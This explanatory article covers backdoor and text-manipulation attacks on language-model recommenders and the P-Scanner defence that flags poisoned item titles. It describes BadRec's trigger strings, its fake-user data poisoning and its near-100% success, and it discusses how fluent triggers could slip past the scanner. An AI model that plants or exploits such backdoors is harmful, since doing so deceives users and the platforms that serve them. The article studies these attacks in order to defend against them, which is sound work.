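# Offline detection of poisoned items in recommender system catalogues before deployment

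## How altered item text can steer a language-model recommender

A recommender system is software that picks which few of a platform's products, films or songs to show a particular user. The catalogue is the full set of these items, with their titles and descriptions. Offline detection of poisoned items means checking the catalogue, before the recommender serves any user, for text that someone has altered to get an item recommended. The subject is young and exists because companies and researchers have begun to build recommenders on large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these recommenders take item text as their main input.

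Older recommenders gave each item a number and learned from clicks, purchases and ratings which items tend to go together. Titles mattered little, if at all. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that text becomes the main basis for the decision in a recommender built on a language model. It adds that merchants typically maintain their own titles and descriptions through interfaces that the platform provides, so the people with the strongest motive to promote an item can also edit part of the model's input. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, names ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies that have used language models in recommendation. Some designs, however, replace titles with learned codes.

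### From a viewing history to an answer

A language-model recommender here means a system in which a large language model reads the user's history and the candidate items as text and generates the recommendation. The prompt contains a statement of the task, the items the user has already chosen, and the item pool, which is the short list of candidates for that request.

*LLaRA* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a film example. The user has watched *Titanic*, *Roman Holiday* and *Gone with the Wind*. The item pool includes *The Wizard of Oz*, *Braveheart*, *Waterloo Bridge* and *Batman & Robin*, and the prompt contains an instruction to choose exactly one. The model outputs "Waterloo Bridge". The titles and instructions are in the same prompt, so anyone who can add text after "Braveheart" in the catalogue can add it to the prompt of every user for whom *Braveheart* is a candidate.

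LLaRA, the system in that example, is one of the two designs relevant to the backdoor tests. It follows each title with an embedding, a list of numbers that a conventional recommender has learned from users' behaviour. Items with similar audiences have similar embeddings. A small trained network converts each embedding into a form the language model can process alongside words. Training starts with titles alone and gradually introduces the embeddings. Liao and colleagues tested LLaRA on pools of about twenty candidates that always included the item the user chose next. On a film dataset, it picked that item in 44 to 47% of cases, depending on which conventional recommender supplied the embeddings. Because the model writes its answer freely, it can name something outside the pool. The untuned language model on which LLaRA is built gave a valid answer to only 44% of the film requests, compared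 with 97% for LLaRA.

The other design, *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses no embeddings and describes each item purely in words. The prompt lists what the user liked and disliked, names one new item, and asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the user will enjoy it. In the paper's sample prompt, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, the new film is *Iron Man*, and the right answer is "No". With only 16 training examples, TALLRec reached an AUC of 67 out of 100 on films. AUC is the chance that the model scores a liked item above a disliked one, so 50 amounts to guessing. Conventional recommenders trained on the same 16 examples stayed at about 50.

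### Fake ratings, altered text and backdoors

Fake ratings are the oldest way to manipulate a recommender. An attacker registers accounts that praise or buy the target item and otherwise behave normally. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a "bandwagon" version, in which the fake accounts also interact with popular items so that the recommender learns to associate the target with those items. One standard remedy is to filter out suspicious accounts before training. A scanner that examines only titles and descriptions can't detect these attacks because they don't change the item's text.

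Fake ratings may achieve little against a recommender that works from text. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four fake-rating attacks on RecFormer, which represents items by their text. They measured exposure, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations include the target item. For sporting goods, exposure was 0.289% before the attacks and 0.283% to 0.299% after them. For beauty products, all four attacks lowered it slightly. Changing a few words in the item titles raised exposure to 1.07% for sporting goods and 1.89% for beauty products, about four times the starting level. It would be a stretch to assume the same of LLaRA, because its embeddings come from interaction data and fake ratings could plausibly influence its recommendations through them.

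Those word changes need no backdoor. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and edits the title until the model ranks the item higher. TextFooler, the method behind the fourfold rise, swaps words for near-synonyms and queries the recommender to see which swaps help. In Zhang and colleagues' main test on sporting goods, it changed 3.4 words per title and used about 88 queries. A cruder method, adding words such as "amazing" and "best" to the end of the title, lowered exposure on two of the three datasets and left it unchanged on the third.

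How visible the changes are in the text depends on the method. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and odd insertions usually raise it. An attack that introduces typos raised the average perplexity of the sporting-goods titles from about 2,160 to about 5,600. TextFooler's synonyms lowered it slightly, and titles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to sound more attractive averaged about 1,770, which made them more predictable to the measuring model than the originals. The GPT-3.5 rewrites gained far less exposure, between 4% and 27% depending on the dataset. Still, a fluent rewrite can contain no odd strings for a scanner to detect, only a persuasive tone that honest sellers also use.

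A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which here is a character, word or sentence in an item's text. Triggers are easier for a text scanner to detect than fluent rewriting, because the trigger must be in the title when the attacker wants the item promoted, and it usually does not belong there. However, the defender does not know which string to look for, and a short one can pass for a typo or a model number.

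Attacks can combine these methods. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the target item's title in the style of items the recommender already tends to recommend, then adds fake interaction sequences to reinforce the effect. A scanner that checks only item text could at best detect the rewritten title, not the fake interactions.

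### BadRec: a backdoor planted through item titles

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) introduced BadRec, the backdoor attack that the first offline scanner was built to stop. The attacker inserts a trigger string into the titles of several items and then creates fake users. Their histories are random clicks or copies of other users' histories, but their next choice is always an item with the trigger. The platform then trains its recommender on the real and fake examples together. Since the fake users share nothing except the trigger in the item they choose, the model learns to recommend items with that trigger to any user.

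Ning and colleagues tried three types of trigger:

- a single character, which they give by its Unicode number, U+0D2E (a letter of the Malayalam script);
- a word, "Ethereal";
- a sentence, "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace".

They placed each trigger either at the end of the title or at a random position in it, and tested all six combinations of trigger and position on LLaRA with three datasets (films, music and video games). Fake examples made up 1% of the training data, or about ten fake users in the music dataset if it had the same size and split as in the original LLaRA study.

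To measure the effect, they added the trigger to the title of one randomly chosen item in each test request's pool and counted how often LLaRA recommended that item. Across the eighteen settings, it did so in 95.7% to 100% of requests. In the film example, adding the trigger to the title of *Braveheart* changed the recommendation from *Waterloo Bridge* to *Braveheart*, even though the embedding of *Braveheart* in the prompt stayed the same. The trigger does not have this effect on a LLaRA trained on clean data, which chose the item with the trigger in at most 7.4% of requests, roughly the rate expected by chance with a pool of about twenty.

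Accuracy on clean requests barely changed, and in seventeen of the eighteen settings it was slightly higher with the backdoor than without. There is no reason to think that poisoning improves a recommender. On the music data, the split would leave 122 test requests, so a rise from 47.5% to 50.4% means only three or four more requests answered correctly. A platform monitoring its accuracy would have seen no warning of the attack.

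The attack also worked on TALLRec, where success meant changing a "No" to a "Yes". Ning and colleagues poisoned one of the 16 examples they used to train TALLRec, so the poisoning rate there was about 6%, not 1%.

The paper describes a scenario in which an employee, such as an engineer or data scientist, plants the backdoor and then sells the trigger to retailers, so that a product appears in the catalogue as "Camera_5v". It also points to firms that outsource training or start from a freely available model because they cannot afford to train their own. Apostol Vassilev, in slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise warns that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". The paper's experiments cover only poisoned training data. A seller acting alone could in principle both add the trigger and poison the data, since sellers edit their own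 titles and can register fake accounts. But poisoning 1% of a training set of ten million histories would take 100,000 fake ones, so an insider or a contractor with access to the data seems more plausible. Small firms that tune a model on a few thousand examples are easier targets.

An ASR near 100% also depends on the poisoned item being in the item pool, where the tests place it. On a large platform, an earlier system that uses less compute has to narrow the catalogue to a short list, and the attacker's item has to make that list.

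### Checking before or during recommendation

An offline scan checks stored items before the platform serves any request, and it never queries the deployed recommender. The result for each item depends only on that item, so the operator can scan it once, store the result, and rescan it when a seller edits the text. P-Scanner, the detector that Ning and colleagues propose alongside BadRec, works this way.

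An online defence runs while a recommendation is being produced, often by querying the recommender again. It might change the user's history and check whether the same item still ranks first, which would be suspicious because recommendations are supposed to follow the user's tastes. This gives the defender evidence of how the recommender behaves, which item titles don't contain. However, it adds computation to live requests while the user waits.

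If the operator scans the catalogue before training and removes the items with triggers, along with the training examples that refer to them, the recommender never learns the backdoor. A scan between training and deployment can remove every item that now carries the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model. A seller who later adds the trigger to a title will activate the backdoor unless the operator scans that edit as well.

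### Measuring a scanner and measuring its effect

Suppose a catalogue holds 100 items, of which 10 are poisoned, and a scanner gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean items | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned items that the scanner flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned (8 of 17, or 47%). A scanner can therefore catch most poisoned items even when more than half of the items it flags are clean. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of the catalogue that is poisoned, which is 10% here.

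Two further measures describe the recommender and are calculated over test requests rather than items. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests in which the recommender suggests the poisoned item. H@1 is the share in which its top recommendation is the item the user actually chose next. The 44 to 47% for LLaRA on films was an H@1.

The table can be used to estimate both ASR and H@1. If every attacked request has one of the ten poisoned items in its pool, each equally often, and the backdoor never fails, ASR is 100% before the scan. Once the operator removes the flagged items, two poisoned items remain and ASR drops to 20%. For H@1, suppose the recommender is right on 45% of clean requests and users' real choices are spread evenly over the 90 clean items. The operator has removed nine of those items, so the right answer is no longer available in one request out of ten. H@1 therefore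 falls to about 40.5%, or stays slightly higher if shorter pools make the remaining choices easier.

Users choose some items more often than others. If hardly anyone in the test set chose the nine removed items, H@1 will hardly change, even though nine honest sellers have lost their listings.

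## P-Scanner: training a language model to flag titles that contain a trigger

P-Scanner is a language model that reads one item title and outputs "yes" if the title contains a trigger and "no" if it does not. Ning and colleagues designed it to recognise inserted text in general, because the operator of a recommender does not know the attacker's trigger. An operator who knew that the trigger was "Ethereal" could find every poisoned item in seconds with a text search. A list of forbidden strings would not help much against an unknown trigger, since BadRec works equally well with a character, a word or a sentence. Training P-Scanner requires examples of titles with triggers, and a defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger has none, so the training procedure makes synthetic ones.

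### Making synthetic triggers

Each training example starts with a clean title. The procedure then picks one of three options at random: no trigger, a single token, or a sentence of 3 to 6 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a single character. The tokens come from the vocabulary of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available language models. This vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

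Drawing from such a large vocabulary keeps the scanner from memorising a short list of suspicious words. But four randomly drawn tokens might read "river cold lamp seven", whereas the sentence trigger in the BadRec tests, "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace", is grammatical English. A scanner trained only on strings of unrelated words might learn to detect gibberish and miss the grammatical trigger.

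For this reason a second language model, the generator, rewrites the raw trigger into something more fluent before the procedure inserts it into the title. Ning and colleagues used a publicly available paraphraser, a model that other developers had already trained to restate a text in different words. Here is how one title, *Roman Holiday*, could become three different training examples (the triggers are invented):

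| Option drawn | Raw trigger | Rewritten trigger | Title the scanner reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | none | none | Roman Holiday | No |
| One token | lamp | lantern | Roman Holiday lantern | Yes |
| Sentence | river cold lamp seven | seven cold lamps by the river | Roman Holiday seven cold lamps by the river | Yes |

The procedure inserts the triggers itself, so the correct answer for each title is known without labelling by hand, and the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

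### Learning to answer yes or no

The scanner receives a fixed instruction, which asks whether the title contains a trigger, followed by the title. Fine-tuning (further training of a model that already handles language well) then adjusts the scanner to make the correct answer more probable. In symbols, it minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct answer | instruction, title),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose the scanner reads "Roman Holiday seven cold lamps by the river" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that example is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If later training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The same formula penalises the scanner for answering "yes" to plain "Roman Holiday", so the examples without a trigger are what discourages it from flagging everything.

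If the three options are equally likely, two of every three training titles are poisoned. That is a higher share than in any real catalogue, and the model will tend to answer "yes" when in doubt. A defender who worries more about removing honest items could draw the "no trigger" option more often without changing the rest of the method.

### More rewritten triggers as training advances

Early in training, most of the triggers are raw tokens. The share that the generator has rewritten then rises linearly. This kind of schedule is called a curriculum because the easy examples come first. Almost any reader would notice something wrong with "Roman Holiday river cold lamp seven", so it is an easier example than "Roman Holiday lantern".

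The schedule also suits the generator, which learns from the scanner's mistakes during training. An untrained scanner makes mistakes more or less at random, so its misses don't show which wordings are hard to detect. By the time rewritten triggers make up most of the examples, the scanner has learned to catch the crude ones, and the triggers it still misses are more informative.

### Training the generator against the scanner

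An off-the-shelf paraphraser has no particular tendency to write triggers that are hard to find. Ning and colleagues give it one by training it against the scanner. Written as a quantity to maximise, the generator's objective is

Σ w · log G(t′ | t).

Here t is the raw trigger, t′ is the rewritten one, and G(t′ | t) is the probability that the generator turns t into t′. The weight w is +1 if the scanner misses the trigger and −1 if the scanner flags it.

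Suppose the generator turns "river cold lamp seven" into "seven cold lamps by the river", and the scanner outputs "no" for the title containing that phrase. The weight is +1, so maximising the objective makes the generator more likely to produce that phrase and others like it. If the scanner outputs "yes", the weight is −1 and the update makes the phrase less likely. The scanner also trains on the same title with "yes" as the correct answer, so it is less likely to miss the phrase again, and the generator must produce a different one to avoid detection.

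The weights are needed because text consists of separate words. If the generator produced an image, the defender could calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the scanner's answer and adjust the generator accordingly. But no slight change turns "lamp" into "lantern". The usual solution is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes something and the defender makes that output more or less probable depending on the result.

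Each sign has a weakness when used alone. With only the +1 weights, the generator would learn less as the scanner improved, because there would be fewer misses to learn from. The −1 weights keep the generator changing, but they only make its own output less likely, without favouring any particular alternative. Once the scanner catches nearly everything, almost every update is of this kind, and long training on such updates can damage a language model's fluency. Neither weight rewards fluent writing, so the method relies on what the paraphraser had learned beforehand to keep the titles fluent.

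### Scanning a catalogue

After training, the operator no longer needs the generator. The scanner reads the titles in the catalogue one by one, and the operator keeps only the items for which it answers "no":

filtered catalogue = { items i in the catalogue : scanner(title of i) = "no" }.

Suppose an attacker changes the title of *Braveheart*, a film Ning and colleagues also use as an example, to "Braveheart Ethereal". The scanner receives the instruction and the altered title. If it answers "yes", the film is removed from the catalogue and can't enter any user's item pool, so its title can't activate the backdoor. If it answers "no", the film stays in the catalogue with the trigger in its title. The scanner also checks unaltered titles, and a wrong "yes" for "Braveheart" would remove the film too.

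P-Scanner's yes-or-no answer is easy to act on, but it does not identify the suspicious part of the title. An operator who knew that "Ethereal" was the problem could delete the word and keep the film, or search for the word in other titles. BadRec places the same trigger in several titles, and a person who saw "Ethereal" at the end of five unrelated film titles would be suspicious. P-Scanner reads each title separately, so it can't detect the repetition. An operator could make up for this by sending flagged items to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically, though this would take the reviewer's time.

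The published rule also uses only the model's answer, so an operator can't adjust how strict it is. A language model assigns a probability to "yes" before it answers, and an operator could instead remove only items for which that probability is above, say, 0.95. This would spare some clean items but let some poisoned ones through.

### Why an inserted trigger should look out of place

P-Scanner depends on the assumption that inserting a trigger makes a title less coherent. A language model is trained on enough text to learn which words usually belong together, so it should be able to detect a title in which some words don't fit.

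An attacker needs a trigger that rarely occurs in clean titles, and rare strings often look odd. Suppose the trigger were "Love". A film catalogue contains many clean titles with that word, and real users pass over most of them. The training data would then include many cases in which a "Love" title was in the item pool and the user chose something else, which would weaken the association that the fake users are meant to create. Any backdoor that did form would also promote all the other films with "Love" in their titles. A letter of the Malayalam script at the end of an English film title is a clear example of a rare string that looks odd.

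The trigger's position also affects how easy it is to detect. "Gone with Ethereal the Wind" is ungrammatical, but "Gone with the Wind Ethereal" could conceivably be a special edition. In a one-word title, the trigger can only go before or after the word, and the scanner has little context to compare it with.

However, a string can be rare in a catalogue and still fit well in a title. Suppose the seller of a video game called *Iron Harbour* renames it "Iron Harbour: Meridian". If few other games have "Meridian" in their names, the word can serve as a trigger, but it is also the sort of word that game publishers put after a colon. Band names are even more difficult because they often consist of words with no obvious connection. "Arctic Monkeys", for example, looks normal only to someone who has heard of the band.

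In such cases training cannot solve the problem, because an honest publisher might have chosen the identical title. A careful human reader who saw only the title would do no better. The operator would need other information, such as the title that the same seller used last month or the name on the publisher's website.

The adversarial loop can make false positives more common. The generator receives a weight of +1 for any trigger that the scanner misses, and the scanner may miss a phrase that really does belong in a title. Suppose the generator turns a raw trigger into "director's cut". The procedure inserts this into *Roman Holiday* and records "yes" as the correct answer because it inserted a trigger. A scanner trained on enough such examples will learn to flag the titles of genuine director's cuts.

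Clean titles can look tampered with even without such training. Ning and colleagues' examples include "301, 302 (1995)", the real title of a South Korean film, which could easily pass for a stray code. A list of MovieLens titles hosted on Hugging Face has "Horseman on the Roof, The (Hussard sur le toit, Le) (1995)" and "Visitors, The (Visiteurs, Les) (1993)". Both entries move the article to the end and add the French title in brackets. Someone who did not know these conventions could reasonably conclude that a second string had been inserted. Shop listings probably look even more suspicious, since many are strings of brand names, sizes and model numbers.

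A language model can also detect a trigger from its familiarity with the original title, without judging coherence. *Braveheart* probably appeared thousands of times in its original training data, so the model can recognise that the title normally ends there. Familiarity should help much less with a product that a small seller listed yesterday, and sellers of obscure products arguably have the most to gain from a trigger. Testing the scanner on invented or very recent names would show how much it relies on each cue.

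### Training on Netflix titles

Ning and colleagues trained P-Scanner on film titles from Netflix and tested it on MovieLens-1M (films), LastFM (music) and Steam (video games). They used a separate source for training to avoid leakage, where test material also appears in the training data. A scanner trained on the test titles might score well by memorising which ones were clean, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it handles titles it had never seen.

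The separation works well for music and games. A few bands and games share a name with a film, but in general a scanner trained on film titles has to apply what it has learned to names of another kind. These two datasets therefore test whether one scanner can serve different sorts of catalogue, which an operator would want to know.

The separation is much weaker for films. The Netflix titles come from the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. *Sample completion, structured correlation, and Netflix problems* (2025) quotes Bennett and Lanning's description of the dataset, which has nearly 18,000 titles and ratings collected between October 1998 and December 2005. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) covers about 4,000 films and dates from February 2003, so all of them came out well before the Netflix data ends.

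Researchers studying how to transfer recommendations from one platform to another have long used the two sources together because they overlap. *Graph Factorization Machines for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2020) matched films by name and year and found 5,565 in both. *A cross-domain recommender system using deep coupled autoencoders* (2021) puts the number above 6,000, based on information from the film database IMDb. Matching by name misses any film whose title the two platforms spell differently, which may explain why the first count is lower.

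Both figures come from MovieLens releases that are larger than MovieLens-1M and include more films. The first study's data has 30,279 users and the second's has more than 150,000, while *Coupled Item-based Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives 6,040 for MovieLens-1M. Still, 5,565 films is nearly a third of the Netflix list, and many of them are probably in MovieLens-1M, which consists of films that ordinary users had watched and rated by the early 2000s.

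The overlap could help the scanner in two ways. If it was trained on an unaltered *Braveheart* with the answer "no", it is less likely to flag the clean title by mistake in the test. It may also detect "Braveheart Ethereal" more easily, because it was trained on the title both with and without additions. How much this matters is unclear, since most of these films were probably already in the underlying language model's pretraining data. Removing the shared films from the training list and repeating the film test would settle the question with little work. Until then, the results for music and games are better evidence of how P-Scanner handles titles it was not trained on.

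Training on an outside list has a practical advantage because the procedure treats every title it starts from as clean. If an operator used the platform's own catalogue and some items were already poisoned, the procedure would sometimes present "Braveheart Ethereal" as an example without a trigger, with "no" as the correct answer. The scanner would then learn to ignore the string it was supposed to find. A list that Netflix compiled in the 2000s, long before anyone built recommenders on large language models, can't contain such triggers.

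The training and test titles are separate, but their triggers are not independent. The one-token training triggers closely resemble the single character and single word used in the tests, and the short-sentence triggers closely resemble the moonlight sentence. The exact test strings are unlikely to appear in training, but the scanner is trained on triggers of the same general form, and the same researchers designed both. An attacker could instead use a doubled space, an unusual hyphen or a particular order of ordinary words, any of which might work as a trigger if it were rare enough in the catalogue. The synthetic examples give P-Scanner little training on such triggers.

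## What P-Scanner caught, missed and wrongly removed

P-Scanner stopped almost every attack that used the Malayalam letter or the moonlight sentence, but it often missed the word "Ethereal". In the worst setting, LLaRA still recommended the attacked item in about half of the requests.

To evaluate P-Scanner, Ning and colleagues repeated their BadRec tests after it had removed the items it flagged. They also measured H@1 on clean requests with the scanner in place. The figures here come from their 2025 preprint, which later became a journal article.

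| Trigger | ASR with no defence | ASR after P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Character (U+0D2E) | 96–100% | about 0% |
| Sentence ("Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace") | 96–100% | 0–9% |
| Word ("Ethereal") | 96–100% | 15–52% |

Each row covers six settings (three datasets and two trigger positions). The middle column gives the range over all eighteen settings.

The paper contains no detection rate, but the ASR allows a rough estimate. Because the backdoor hardly ever fails, the ASR after scanning should be close to the share of attacked titles that the scanner missed. If so, the detection rate was nearly 100% for the character trigger, at least 90% for the sentence trigger, and between just under half and about 85% for the word trigger.

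The character result is the least impressive of the three, because a few lines of code that search for non-Latin letters would also find a Malayalam letter in a list of English film titles. Such a rule would wrongly flag a band that writes its name in Japanese. A language model might do better there, but the ASR doesn't show whether it does.

The sentence is a harder test because it is grammatical English. P-Scanner still caught it nearly every time, probably because a whole sentence rarely belongs after a title. A single English word is easier to miss. The 52% comes from adding "Ethereal" to the end of artist names in LastFM, where it could easily be part of a band's name.

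Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GuardAgent, although the attacks they tested swapped words for near-synonyms and planted no trigger. Changes to single words were harder for GuardAgent to detect than typos or promotional phrases, and more so in Yelp business names than in Amazon product titles. They attribute the difference to business names being more varied.

An attacker can also put the same word in several titles, as BadRec does. Suppose the scanner misses each title with a probability of 0.52, independently of the others. If the attacker alters five titles, the chance that the scanner misses at least one is 1 − 0.48⁵, or 97%, and the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%. An operator who only deletes the flagged items will therefore probably leave a working poisoned item in the catalogue. Searching for the shared word, "Ethereal", would find all five, but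 the operator would first have to notice it among the flagged titles, some of which are honest.

Ning and colleagues show the TALLRec results in charts without exact values. Testing a second recommender adds little evidence about detection, because P-Scanner reads only the title and should classify "Braveheart Ethereal" the same way whether the platform uses LLaRA or TALLRec. The TALLRec test is more useful for checking that removing items also protects a recommender that judges one item at a time. Removal should protect it, since the platform has no reason to run TALLRec on an item that is no longer in the catalogue.

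### Correct recommendations lost to false alarms

On LastFM with the character trigger at the end, P-Scanner stopped nearly all the attacks, but LLaRA's H@1 on clean requests fell from 50.4% to 41.0%, a loss of almost one in five correct recommendations. Because nobody had tampered with these requests, the scanner most likely caused the drop by removing artists with genuine names.

The paper doesn't give the FPR either. A simple estimate comes from running the earlier H@1 calculation in reverse, on the assumption that the scanner is equally likely to remove any artist:

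H@1 after = H@1 before × (1 − FPR).

Substituting 0.410 and 0.504 gives a false positive rate of about 19%. At that rate, the scanner would remove about 860 genuine artists from the whole LastFM catalogue, which has 4,606 artists in the version Liao and colleagues used for LLaRA. This figure is an inference, and there are good reasons to think it could be too high or too low.

The true FPR could be higher because removing items also shortens the pool. Suppose LLaRA would have wrongly chosen Artist A, the right answer is Artist B, and the scanner removes A. LLaRA then has another chance to choose B. If s is the chance that it gets this second choice right, the formula becomes

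H@1 after = (1 − FPR) × [H@1 before + (1 − H@1 before) × FPR × s].

If s is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, an FPR of 24% gives the same 41.0%. False alarms can therefore improve some answers and worsen others, and H@1 measures only the net effect.

The true FPR could also be lower, because the test requests involve few of the artists. About 122 requests have at most 122 different right answers, or 2.6% of the catalogue. H@1 would fall sharply if the scanner flagged a few popular artists with odd names, even if it left most of the catalogue alone, but would hardly change if it mainly flagged obscure artists.

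Unlike the test, a live platform could also replace a removed item with the next candidate, so users would still see a full list. They might accept the replacement, in which case the drop in H@1 would overstate the inconvenience to them, but the replacement would not help the artist who was removed.

Ning and colleagues already had the clean titles and the trained scanner, so they could easily have measured the FPR directly by counting how many of those titles the scanner flagged. That count would include every artist equally, regardless of which ones the test users had chosen.

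### What happens without fine-tuning

Two ablations, which test a system with one part removed, show how much P-Scanner depends on its training. In the first, Ning and colleagues used the scanner's language model without fine-tuning it on synthetic triggers. On Steam with the word trigger at the end, H@1 on clean requests fell from 46.5% to 10.7%, which means LLaRA lost 77% of its correct recommendations. By the formula above, the scanner had removed about three quarters of the genuine games.

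The fall is too large to be explained by chance. The Steam data that Liao and colleagues prepared for LLaRA has 11,938 user histories, so setting aside a tenth for testing would give roughly 1,190 requests. More plausibly, the model had no standard for what counts as a trigger. Game titles often contain invented words, numbers and subtitles, and asking a model about hidden triggers encourages it to answer "yes". The main benefit of fine-tuning may therefore come from the examples without a trigger, which teach the scanner to leave clean titles unchanged.

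A language model without such training doesn't always flag too many clean titles. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a model given only an instruction flagged 2% of clean Amazon titles and caught 32% of the altered ones. Those tests used different models, prompts and attacks, any of which could explain the difference. An operator can't assume which way an untrained scanner will err, but running it on a few hundred titles known to be clean would reveal an error as large as the one on Steam.

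The second ablation removes the generator, so the scanner learns only from raw triggers. This is the right comparison for judging whether the adversarial training is worth its extra computation, but the three test triggers suit it poorly. A generator can turn unrelated words into a fluent phrase but can do little with a single letter. Only the moonlight sentence is the kind of fluent phrase the generator is supposed to prepare the scanner for, and a convincing test would need many of them.

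### A combined score that rewards deleting items

Ning and colleagues summarise each defence in one number that rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a fall in H@1:

score = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in H@1) + 1] / 2.

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1. The term max(0, …) counts a change in the opposite direction as zero, so a defence gets no extra credit if H@1 rises. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that lowers ASR from 1 to 0 without affecting H@1 scores 1. For P-Scanner on LastFM with the character trigger at the end, if ASR falls from 1 to 0, the score is (1 − 0.094 + 1) / 2, or about 0.95. This is close to the maximum even though LLaRA lost almost a fifth of its correct answers with the scanner.

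The formula comes from research on image classifiers. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare ways of removing backdoors from models that sort small photographs into ten categories. Before any defence, those models averaged 91.2% accuracy and 95.7% ASR. A defence that broke the models so badly that both figures fell to zero would score (0.957 − 0.912 + 1) / 2, or 0.52, barely more than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

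LLaRA starts with an H@1 of about 0.5, so it has much less accuracy to lose. A defence that deletes the entire catalogue also lowers both measures to zero, because LLaRA has nothing left to recommend. The loss of all its correct answers takes only about 0.25 off the score, while stopping the attacks adds about 0.5. Deleting everything therefore scores about 0.75. The exact value for LastFM with the word trigger at the end is 0.742, which is higher than P-Scanner's score:

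| Defence on LastFM, word trigger at the end | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| P-Scanner | 0.711 |
| Deleting every item | 0.742 |
| P-Scanner without fine-tuning | 0.775 |

The value for deleting every item is calculated from the starting ASR and H@1; Ning and colleagues did not test this. They did test the version without fine-tuning, which has the highest score in the table even though the lack of fine-tuning made the scanner remove most of the genuine games on Steam. On MovieLens with the word trigger at the end, that version scored 0.831 and the full P-Scanner scored 0.830. The two are effectively tied, because with about 95 film requests, one more successful attack would change the score by about 0.005.

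Subtracting the score for deleting everything from the score for a scanner gives a simple rule. The starting values cancel out, and the difference is

(H@1 after the scan − ASR after the scan) / 2.

A scanner therefore scores higher than an empty catalogue only if, after scanning, H@1 is higher than ASR. P-Scanner fails this condition on LastFM because ASR is still 52% and H@1 can't have been much above 50% to begin with. Almost any operator would still prefer P-Scanner's catalogue to an empty one.

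Dividing each fall by its starting value would correct the worst of this. H@1 falling from 0.5 to zero would count as a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, and deleting everything would score 0.5, the same as doing nothing. The change matters most for scanners that flag too much. On Steam, even if the version without fine-tuning stopped every attack, it could score at most 0.82 under the published formula and about 0.62 under the corrected one.

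Even the corrected score gives attacked and clean requests equal weight, though attacked requests may be rare on a real platform. If one request in 1,000 had a poisoned item in its pool, lowering ASR from 100% to zero would prevent one manipulated recommendation per 1,000 requests, while a fall in H@1 from 50.4% to 41.0% would mean about 94 fewer correct ones. A manipulated recommendation for a fraudulent product may do far more harm than a poor choice of band, so an operator could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy. But the acceptable loss should depend on the platform and the threat, and a fixed formula can't reflect either.

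The scores from another setting provide a check on the estimated FPR of 19%. On LastFM with the word trigger at the end, H@1 after the scan was about 46% by the rule above. The score for deleting everything implies that ASR started 48.4 percentage points above H@1. Since ASR can't exceed 100%, H@1 started at 51.6% or lower. It therefore fell by at most about 6 points, and the simple formula gives an FPR of 11% or less. The clean artist names are the same in both settings, so if Ning and colleagues used the same trained scanner, its true FPR can't have changed. The difference between the estimates must then come from the two versions of LLaRA, which they trained on differently poisoned data, or from chance in a small test set.

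### One trigger of each type and about a hundred test requests

The fractions that Ning and colleagues report for LastFM are consistent with a test set of 122 requests, which is what Liao and colleagues' split would leave. If the test set was that size, a fall in H@1 from 50.4% to 41.0% would mean about 11 fewer correct recommendations.

The film test is even smaller. Ning and colleagues name the dataset as MovieLens-1M, whose 6,040 users would provide about 600 test requests, but the fractions they report suggest about 95. That fits the smaller MovieLens 100K, which has 943 user histories and was used by Liao and colleagues for LLaRA. MovieLens 100K is an earlier dataset, so its films probably overlap with the Netflix training titles too.

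Results from so few requests have wide margins of error. The reported 52% success rate on LastFM would correspond to 63 of 122 attacks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard confidence interval for proportions) of 43% to 60%. The scanner may therefore have stopped slightly more or slightly less than half of these attacks, but it clearly missed many of them.

The textbook formula for the margin of error is unsuitable for the results near zero. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve. If none of 122 attacks succeeds, the formula gives a margin of exactly zero, as though the scanner could never fail. But if the true ASR were 2.4%, all 122 attacks would still fail about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such margins for language model tests with fewer than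 a few hundred cases, and recommends Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small samples. It also points out that the theorem does not apply to measures that are not simple averages. The combined score is not a simple average because it combines results from attacked and clean requests and cuts off negative values.

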